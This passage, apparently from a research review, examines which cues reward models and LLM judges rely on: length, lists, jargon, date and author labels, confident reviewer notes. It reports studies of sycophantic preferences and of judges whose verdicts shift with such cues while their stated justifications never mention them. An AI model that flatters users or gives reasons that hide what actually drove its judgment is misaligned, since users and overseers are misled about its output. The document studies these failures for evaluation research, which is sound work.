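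The oddest cue is environmental sustainability, which carried a 34-point penalty in Community Alignment. The rejected responses suggest that annotators disliked it because it was irrelevant to the request. For example, a beginner who asked for help building a website got an answer that began with the environmental impact of being online. Community Alignment had prompted a model for four answers with diverse values, and some raised sustainability when nobody had asked about it. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of those annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize sustainability in general, including for users who do ask about it.

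Movva and colleagues also used a feature to repair a dataset. On LMArena, refusal was the most strongly dispreferred feature. In the pairs where it was strongest, the request was typically toxic and the winning response complied. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature, then trained a reward model on the modified dataset. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Its other scores stayed within the margin of error. The same swap changed the arena ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. The voters did prefer the unsafe responses, so the swap replaced their judgment with a criterion the researchers considered better.

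### Agreement with the user

The best-known claim about a cue's validity in preference data, that people prefer responses that agree with them, comes from a regression by Sharma and colleagues on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more polite, more concise or closer to the user's stated beliefs, and a Bayesian logistic regression predicted the human choice from these comparisons. It predicted 71.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis.

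Truthfulness also had a positive weight, though retellings tend to omit this. Several of the 23 features are not cues in Brunswik's sense, because whether a response is "more truthful" or "more relevant" is GPT-4's judgment of its quality rather than something a reader can observe in the text. This may partly explain why these features predict HH-RLHF choices so well, while those of Movva and colleagues, which ignore the prompt, predict them poorly.

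Later work has narrowed the claim. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and dispreferred responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred ones offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two responses were equally agreeable.

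The margins also depend on whether the user was right.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the original finding, agreement with the user is associated with a response being preferred mostly where agreement is defensible. Only the arena's voters favored agreement most when the user was wrong. The HH-RLHF labels can still do harm, because if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, even when annotators preferred it for good reasons.

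These labels may not be what makes language models sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and sees no preference labels, sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Sharma and colleagues (2023) had also observed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. The 2026 study covers models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so it is weaker evidence about training that optimizes hard against a reward model.

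### Is length a bias or information?

Researchers disagree more about length than about any other cue. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their length, found a strong correlation, and argued that it contradicts human intent because length alone should not determine helpfulness. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also treats length as a spurious correlation: annotators may unconsciously associate long answers with good ones, and the reward model learns this association. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot arena, more cautiously argues that the effect of a longer or more confident style is hard to separate from users' real preferences.

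A correlation between length and score cannot settle this, because it involves no criterion. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic translation scoring, gives a definition that could:

bias(l) = average score at length l − true quality

Measuring length bias requires comparing texts of the same true quality. In such comparisons, the translation metrics give longer translations lower scores than equally good short ones, so a length bias need not favor long answers.

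*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) concludes that length affects preference mainly through the amount of information it adds. GPT-4 answered questions under various instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times over lost more often than not, and so did rambling answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. An instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50 to 70 percent.

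These results count against the idea that the judge simply rewards a high word count. They show less about quality, because the criterion is a GPT-4 judge's preference, and that judge's preference for detail is part of what is in dispute. But in the paper's own example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, the judge chose an answer of more than 500 words and the human voters chose a much shorter one.

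Attempts to remove the influence of length from reward models provide human-labeled evidence on whether length predicts preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two such methods. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall agreement with annotators and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. The methods therefore removed something the annotators wanted. The paper also cites opposing evidence from work in which controlling for length shrank the gains that human evaluators had reported and substantially reordered model rankings.

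Much of the disagreement is about which quantity to call validity. Bu and colleagues' result is about the correlation between length and preference, which is real wherever people want detail and longer answers contain more of it. The charge of bias is about the effect of length when content is held fixed, which the pasted answers suggest is zero or negative. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies this distinction in a test using school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. The test requires only that verbosity never lift a wrong answer above a right one, so a reward model can still use length in other cases.

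The criterion is still disputed, because informativeness is also only a cue. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images, where an informative answer can be wrong. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32 percent of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was worse in half the pairs, the same judges did only slightly better than guessing.

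## Utilization: which cues a reward model or judge relies on

Utilization is easier to measure than validity because it needs no criterion, and anyone with access to the judge can change a response and score it again. As with validity, saying that a judge "relies on length" can refer to a correlation, a regression weight or a causal effect, and methods differ in which of these they measure. The causal effect matters most for a reward model because training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score.

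### Regressing scores on cues

The easiest method is to record the cues in existing responses and regress the scores on them. This has the same weakness as regressing quality on cues. A listed cue's coefficient also includes the effect of any unlisted cue that tends to accompany it, and a written answer has too many features to list.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives sentiment as an example. If the negative texts in a test set also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the gap between the average scores of positive and negative texts reflects all of these differences. The gap can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores.

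### Rewriting a response

An experiment avoids the problem by changing only one cue in a response. The original and the changed version form a counterfactual pair. Researchers usually have a language model write the changed version, with an instruction such as "make the sentiment negative and change nothing else."

In practice the rewriter also corrects spelling, tidies grammar and shifts the tone, and the reward model may respond to any of these changes. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews and a cue that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o also fixed the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. The comparison suggests that an opening vowel lowers the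 score by 2 points, but the typos probably caused the difference.

Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), corrects for this by rewriting twice:

1. Take a response that has the attribute and rewrite it so that it does not.
2. Rewrite the result so that it has the attribute again.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it.
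4. Do the reverse for responses that lacked the attribute to begin with, and average the differences.

The calculation does not use the original's score. In the example, the second rewrite started with "It was great" and kept the corrected spelling. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect of the opening vowel is zero.

To see why this works, split the score into t, which depends on the attribute, and o, which depends on everything the rewriter might disturb:

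original: t(1) + o

first rewrite: t(0) + o′

second rewrite: t(1) + o″

The original's score minus the first rewrite's is t(1) − t(0) + (o − o′), which includes the effect of the corrected typos. The second rewrite's score minus the first's is t(1) − t(0) + (o″ − o′). If the rewriter has the same off-target effects on both versions, o″ − o′ averages to zero. Factual changes can also cancel out. In another review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend", so both versions that RATE compares include the breakup.

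The proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score separately from the attribute. The first assumption probably doesn't fully hold for length. A rewriter tends to add detail when lengthening a response and cut it when shortening, so the two versions also differ in detail, and RATE counts that difference as an effect of length. The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower the score more in a long answer than in a short one. The estimate then describes only text in the rewriter's clean style.

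When Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero. They also tested a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model, since length should barely affect its output. As they made long reviews in the sample increasingly positive, the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of length rose, the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative, and RATE's estimate did not change. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

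On leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artifact of the simple comparison, which is a reason to doubt that the 0.72 correlation on WebGPT measures the effect of length itself. Singhal and colleagues' other finding still stands, that a policy trained on such scores more than doubled the length of its answers. Both can hold if a reward model responds mainly to the content of longer answers, because a policy is free to add content, while a rewriter is instructed to keep it unchanged.

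Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to responses that lack it sometimes has a substantially different effect from removing it from responses that have it. For a policy that starts out writing short answers, the relevant effect is that of lengthening them.

### Swapping a label

Changing a label, such as a date or an author's profession, leaves the response itself unchanged, so this method needs no rewriter. *The Silent Judge* used 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit-based dataset ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. When the first explanation was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 percent of pairs. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first in 42 percent, a shift of 30 points. The shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 points. On the stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini, though with 100 pairs a 4-point shift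 is a net change of only four verdicts and could be chance. Labels describing the author also had an effect. GPT-4o favored an "expert" over an "unknown source" by 18 points on the explanations, and Gemini favored "human" stories over "LLM" ones by 22. None of the judges' justifications for their verdicts mentioned a label.

The paper defines its shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the numbers it reports are differences between two selection rates. If a swap moves 40 verdicts toward the favored label and 10 away from it, 50 verdicts have flipped but the difference is 30. The difference cancels out random changes in verdict, whereas a count of flips includes them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, count flips, so they also send every original prompt twice and subtract:

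excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on plain repetition

A judge that changes 12 percent of its verdicts with the cue and 8 percent without it has an excess of 4 points. An effect counts as a bias here only if the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 5 points.

Across the six judges and six kinds of label in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the average shift was 18 points on the explanations, where judges mentioned the label in about 10 percent of their justifications, and 23 points on the stories, where they mentioned it in about 2 percent. The results differed widely between judges and labels.

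| Label | Material | Judge | Size of shift (points) | Justifications mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Explanations | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Date | Explanations | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Date | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Author's education | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Explanations | Qwen3-235B | 3 | 46% |
| Author's ethnicity | Explanations | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 25% |
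| Author's gender | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 0% |

The shifts measure utilization, and whether they are errors depends on the labels' validity. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and experts are more often right than strangers. The researchers invented the labels, so they predicted nothing in these experiments, but the judges couldn't have known that. The 71-point preference for stories dated 2025 is harder to justify.

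Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Swapping the order of the two answers hardly changed the 2026 LLM judges' verdicts, but it did change the verdicts of all eight decision models. Every decision model also showed a bias in at least three of the twelve tests, and the cues mostly reversed verdicts that had been close to even.

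Lukassen and colleagues also placed some cues on either the better or the worse answer. A fake citation on the worse answer can mislead a judge that trusts citations. If the judge distrusts them, its verdict stays the same, so the citation has to be on the better answer for the test to detect that distrust.

Tone had the study's largest effect. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Tone may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-4 Turbo produced the emotional versions in a single rewrite. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity, so an angry or fearful rewrite may also have removed some of the clarity that made the answer better.

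### A reviewer's note to a judge with tools

A judge that can check the work directly should rely less on such labels. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could use tools, for example to run code, query databases or search the web, while grading another AI agent's work. Each judge graded about 980 tasks with known outcomes, three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its own majority verdict.

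Judges reversed 11 percent of their correct verdicts after a note with a passing remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work, and 31 percent after a note with a confident assessment attributed to a senior domain expert. These figures are averages over every combination of judge and dataset; pooling the tasks gives 8 and 26 percent. Majority voting reduces random flips, but the figures don't subtract those that a second vote without a note would produce. This matters more for the passing remark because its effect is smaller.

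The wording of the note also had a large effect. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note listed kinds of error that might be present in the agent's work. The judge marked 46 to 65 percent of the error types it had previously left unmarked when the note was worded as an assertion that they were present, compared with 22 to 24 percent when it was worded only as a request to check for them. Using "definitely" in the note had almost three times the effect of using "possibly".

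How much a judge should defer again depends on the cue's validity. The judges were right 70 to 76 percent of the time on their own, and the notes always contradicted them, so the notes were right only about a quarter of the time. A real expert's note would presumably be right more often. With Sonnet 4.6, the expert's note overturned 78 correct verdicts and fixed 81 wrong ones, so accuracy barely changed. With Claude Opus 4.7, it overturned 287 correct verdicts and fixed 150 wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 76 to 62 percent.

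### Reading internal features

Researchers with access to a reward model's weights can also look for cues inside the network. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases where a reward model reverses its preference although the substance of both responses stays the same. In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and the model prefers the better answer, "August 2, 1776", to "July 4, 1776". The preference reverses when the August answer ends with a warning about possible harm and the July answer ends with a sentence calling the response helpful and safe.

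To find out what changed inside the network, they applied a sparse autoencoder to its internal state. Movva and colleagues used the same tool on embeddings. The altered inputs activated a distinct set of features, and a small classifier could use those features to detect reversed preferences. The same separation was almost invisible in the raw internal state.

An active feature need not affect the score, however. In Laubrock's study, the models' internal states distinguished human from AI text, but their answers did not. Showing utilization requires suppressing the feature and scoring the response again. In the study of reward models, suppressing the suspect features substantially reduced the wrong preferences. Descriptions of features can also match them only loosely, as they did for Movva and colleagues. And a search based on particular alterations finds the features that those alterations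 activate, so it can miss cues that nobody thought to vary.

### Recognizing a cue and being influenced by it

The gap between representing a cue and using it also shows up in behavior. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) built 500 scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact. In one test, one source had been correct in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked a model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which version of the fact the model supported. They then swapped the two records, left everything else the same, and measured how far the model's choices moved. A model that relied only on track record would move by 100 percentage points.

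| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but the effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. The last column measures whether it mattered to the models that agreeing reports came from separate observations rather than a single shared one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to this independence and hardly at all to track records. GPT-6 Sol did the opposite, though its response to independence rose to 42 points when the reports were arranged differently. The weight a single model gives a cue therefore depends on the context.

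How heavily a model relies on a cue also depends on the prompt. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of track records on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points. Organizing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. The effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout. The models were choosing between conflicting reports, not grading responses, so the numbers do not transfer to LLM judges. But the results show that quizzing a model about a cue is a poor way to find out how heavily it relies on that cue.

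### How much of a verdict the rubric explains

Many LLM judges grade a response on several criteria before giving an overall verdict, so another check is how well the criterion scores explain the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges compare answers to 500 difficult chatbot queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. They regressed the overall verdict on the five scores, using either a linear regression or one with squares and products of the scores, and called the share of variance explained "schematic adherence".

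The linear version of schematic adherence has the same form as R_s², the square of consistency in the lens model equation, but its predictors are the judge's own ratings instead of observable cues. For GPT-4o mini, the linear regression explained 70 percent of the variance, equivalent to an R_s of 0.84. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it explained 26 percent with reasoning switched on and 7 to 10 percent without. Adding nonlinear terms explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more, so simple interactions between the criteria do not account for most of the unexplained variance.

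Low adherence means that the rubric scores explain the judge's verdicts poorly. The rest could come from a consideration missing from the rubric, randomness or failures in the procedure, and low adherence alone cannot distinguish between them. For example, the software recorded no preference when it could not extract an answer, which would weaken the relationship between scores and verdicts for a judge that often broke the format.

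High adherence does not prove that a judge based its verdict on the rubric. The judge could pick a winner first and then give it high marks on every criterion, and the ratings would still predict the verdict perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. This is what we would expect if judges did something like that, although good answers may also tend to be good in several ways. Even perfect adherence would not rule out reliance on length, because longer answers might get higher marks for completeness, and length would then affect the verdict through the rubric.

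### What a judge's stated reasons are worth

The absence of a cue from a judge's justification is almost no evidence that the cue didn't affect the verdict. Dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points but never appeared in its justifications. A mention is not proof of influence either. When Qwen3-235B judged the explanations, the author's ethnicity came up in almost half of its justifications but barely changed its verdicts.

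A judge's stated reason sometimes accurately identifies the cue it relied on. One of Brown and colleagues' judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database, but still marked the work as failed and wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

In another case, the influence of the expert's note was hidden. An agent's answer cited a Wikipedia page in a footnote without a link. The judge passed the answer without the note, on the grounds that the footnote implied the link, but failed it with the note, on the grounds that a footnote is not a link. Both readings are defensible, and the failing justification describes a real gap in the answer, so the note's effect is visible only when the two runs are compared. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether rankings and explanations stay stable when irrelevant cues change but the texts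 do not.

Stated reasons are therefore more useful as hypotheses than as findings. If a judge cites completeness as its reason for choosing an answer, an auditor can pad the losing answer with text that adds nothing and run the comparison again. If the padded answer now wins, and rerunning the original comparison does not also reverse the result, then length influenced the judge's choice even though its stated reason was completeness.

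## Matching: do the weights fit the validities?

Whether a judge's reliance on a cue is a fault depends on how well the cue predicts quality. A judge overuses a cue when its scores depend on the cue more strongly than quality does, and underuses the cue when its scores depend on it less strongly than quality does. It reverses a cue when its scores rise with the cue but quality tends to fall, or vice versa.

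"More strongly" requires a common scale, because a noisy judge has weak correlations with every cue and would seem to underuse them all. Dividing by R_e and R_s solves this:

corr(X, Ŷ_e) = corr(X, Y_e) / R_e

corr(X, Ŷ_s) = corr(X, Y_s) / R_s

The left sides are the cue's correlations with the predicted criterion and the predicted score. The division works because regression residuals do not correlate with any listed cue. For the two-cue judge in the worked example, length has a correlation of 0.32 with predicted quality and 0.71 with the judge's predicted score, so the judge overuses it. For evidence, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.71, so the judge underuses it.

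We can use counterfactual pairs to compare how often people and the judge choose the version with more of the cue. If the judge chooses that version half the time, the cue has no effect on its choices on average.

### How a reversed cue can go unnoticed

Suppose quality again has a weight of 0.6 on evidence and 0.2 on length, and the two cues are uncorrelated. A judge with exactly these weights has an achievement of 0.40 and picks the better answer in 63 percent of pairs. If the judge's weight on length is −0.2 instead, G falls only to (0.36 − 0.04) / 0.40 = 0.80, close to the average of 0.81 for people in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. Achievement falls to 0.32, and the judge still picks the better answer in 60 percent of pairs. But when two answers differ only in length, the judge's weights always favor the shorter one, which is worse.

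A wrong weight is even harder to detect when the cues in the test set usually agree. The correct weights and the equal weights of the original two-cue judge choose different winners only when the better-supported answer is also the shorter one, and even then in only about 30 percent of those pairs. If those pairs make up a tenth of the test set, the two sets of weights agree on 97 percent of it.

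High benchmark scores do not rule out a strong reliance on format. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) reports strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis among top-ranking models on the RewardBench benchmark, as well as in GPT-4 and human evaluators.

### Five cues, one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured both sides of the lens for five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per cue. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were mostly about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and rewrote it twice, following the RATE protocol, to produce one version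 with more of the cue and one with less.

Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote was the criterion. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as LLM judges.

The study's "skew" is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the cue. It measures utilization when the judge is a model and the cue's validity when the judges are people, with human choice as the criterion. "Miscalibration" is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority. Despite its name, it measures achievement rather than matching, because two judges can favor a cue equally often and still disagree about individual pairs.

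| Cue | People chose more of it | Reward models chose more of it | Disagreement | Use by reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% | Matched |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often | 40.6% | Roughly matched |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% | Reversed |
| Vagueness | under 50% | about 61% | over 50% | Reversed |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | Underused as a sign of a worse answer |

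Across the five cues, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. The cues' mean correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. Because the signs are opposite, the model on average reversed the human preference rather than exaggerating it, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences. Their general term, "overreliance", fits jargon poorly because people rejected the jargon-heavy version about four times in five, while the reward models chose it about half the time.

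Structure is the clearest exception. The reward models liked lists about as much as people did, though this makes lists a good cue only if human choice is the right criterion. (The study's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably a copying error.)

Reward models chose the more sycophantic version no more often than people did, while the LLM judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. The result for reward models may not generalize, since *One Bias After Another* found problems with sycophancy in five high-quality reward models in 2026. Even in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, reward models and people disagreed about which version was better in 40.6 percent of the sycophancy comparisons, not far below the 50 percent expected if each chose at random.

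### What 100 pairs can support

Ties and split votes left 85 to 98 usable pairs per cue, so a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The gaps of 26 to 27 points for length and jargon are too large to be chance. But "matched" for structure only means that any gap is probably smaller than about 10 points. Samples of this size also cannot reliably rank four reward models whose rates are similar.

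The human labels are also noisy. The three annotators were unanimous on only about 14 of the 89 length pairs (16%). Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if they could declare a tie, as these annotators could. The annotators tended to prefer the shorter version overall, but the winner of any particular pair was close to arbitrary, so the disagreement figure for length is hard to interpret. Agreement was highest for vagueness, with 56 of 98 pairs unanimous, but Bharadwaj and colleagues labeled those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

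The pairs also don't isolate each cue perfectly. In the paper's example for length, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, a daily duration and a stress hormone. A reader who prefers the short version may dislike the wordiness or may not want the extra facts.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4 percent.

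Preferences about structure have the same direction in the training labels, the reward models and the human experiment. The training labels slightly favor jargon, but people in the experiment rejected it. Both preferences can be genuine, because technical terms tend to accompany expert content in ordinary responses, while the experiment's rewrites added them to an answer whose content was supposed to stay the same. A reward model can therefore match a cue's correlation with preference in its training data and still misestimate the effect of adding the cue.

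The training labels do not explain the reward models' preference for length and vagueness. Both cues correlated with the labels about as they did with the human choices in the experiment, where people leaned away from them, yet the reward models leaned toward them. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical analysis of policies trained directly on preferences, describes two ways a policy can come to rely on an irrelevant feature. Preferred responses may contain more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with one that matters. The first mechanism fits structure and jargon. Neither mechanism obviously fits a cue that correlates negatively with the labels, so the preference for length probably has another source, as much of it did in WebGPT.

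### Retraining against the cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response showed the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models to prefer the chosen response over the altered one. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue and, for structure and jargon, added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

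Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, though the effect differed by cue.

| Cue | Change in how often models chose more of it (points) | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
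| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because they treat the scores before and after retraining as separate samples even though both come from the same pairs.

Agreement got slightly worse for structure and sycophancy. We would expect this because the new pairs always penalize the cue, regardless of what people think of it. Penalizing a cue helps when a model favors it more than people do. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so the penalty made them favor both too little. Anyone using this method therefore has to measure the cue's validity first.

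Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, even though the models' preference for jargon had shifted by 26 points. This suggests that the benchmark would not have revealed the original problem. Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results. The rate for length fell to 45.2 percent, still well above the 33.7 percent for people, while the rate for jargon fell to about 23 percent, close to the 20.9 percent for people. GPT-4o made both the training and the test rewrites with the same kind of instructions, so the correction may be weaker for jargon from another source.

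### The full equation applied to language models

Testing one cue at a time cannot provide a useful G. In November 2026, Laubrock fitted the full lens model equation to language models' judgments of whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The criterion was authorship rather than response quality, and none of the models was a reward model, so the numbers are not estimates for reward models. But in this task the investigator knows the right answer for each text without relying on annotators.

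The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which further training had turned into assistants. One set of texts contained 300 chat messages cut to 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. The other sets contained segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. A model's judgment was the log-odds it gave to "AI" over "human", averaged over both orders of the two options.

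Laubrock measured accuracy with d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons on the same prompt, by 0.34 on average. Several values were well below zero, including −0.81 for the post-trained Gemma 3 12B on the chats. A model with such a score must be responding to some cues in the wrong direction, because a general tendency to answer "human" shifts the judgments of all texts alike and cannot make d′ negative.

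For the lens analysis, Laubrock recorded 34 cues in each chat message, including word length, readability and parts of speech. Together they predicted authorship with an R_e of 0.56, or 0.40 on held-out messages. On held-out messages, G was −0.49 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus after its first stage of post-training. OLMo 2 was the exception, with a G of +0.37 after the same stage. Before post-training, Qwen3 was already at −0.53, while the other base models ranged from −0.28 to −0.04.

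The models with negative values took long words, adjectives, nouns and difficult sentences as signs of AI writing. But in this set, the students used more long words and adjectives, and the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype from text about earlier, more formal chatbots, but the study cannot test this.

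When G is negative, greater consistency makes a judge worse. With an R_e of 0.40 and a G of −0.58, the listed cues would contribute −0.23 to a perfectly consistent judge's achievement, and their contribution would be closer to zero for an erratic judge. *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* warns that a G calculated from separate regressions for each judge can be hard to interpret, which limits these estimates. Many of the 34 properties are also correlated with one another, so the analysis shows which properties the answers track but not which ones cause them.

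In a second task, the models that Laubrock analyzed judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. After post-training, they overused length, treating long, detailed reviews as truthful although length correlated with truthfulness at only 0.03. They underused first-person pronouns, ignoring them even though they were the most valid single cue at −0.33. Post-training lowered G from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. Even with a G of 0.83, the Gemma base model was only slightly better than chance. Much of the variance in the base models' judgments came from whether a review was positive or negative, which the cue analysis had held constant.

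### Two lenses in series

A poor G does not show whether a judge failed to detect a cue or detected it and used it badly. This is hard to find out for a person, but we can inspect a language model's internal states. Laubrock's two lenses therefore separate encoding a cue in those states from using it to produce an answer. Zhang and colleagues made a similar distinction using only behavior.

The encoding worked well. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal states, reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well, so the valid cues were fairly ordinary features of the text.

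To locate the failure, Laubrock swapped internal states between a base model and its fine-tuned version and checked which swaps changed the answers. In both models tested, swapping the states at the text positions halfway through the network had no effect, but swapping those at the later question and answer positions carried over the whole difference in answers. In one of the models, the states at the text positions also mattered in the lower layers. Post-training had therefore mainly changed the readout, but in that model it had also changed the encoding.

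Post-training can also repair a readout. The Apertus base model ranked true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", in the wrong order (d′ = −0.88), although probes could separate them perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers were perfect too. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of two models and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true but none to judge whether a text came from an AI.

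This suggests that the training labels determine how a model weights the cues it represents. Laubrock tested the idea by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in most conditions, about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. The authorship labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that AI wrote the more formal texts. The table gives d′ after training.

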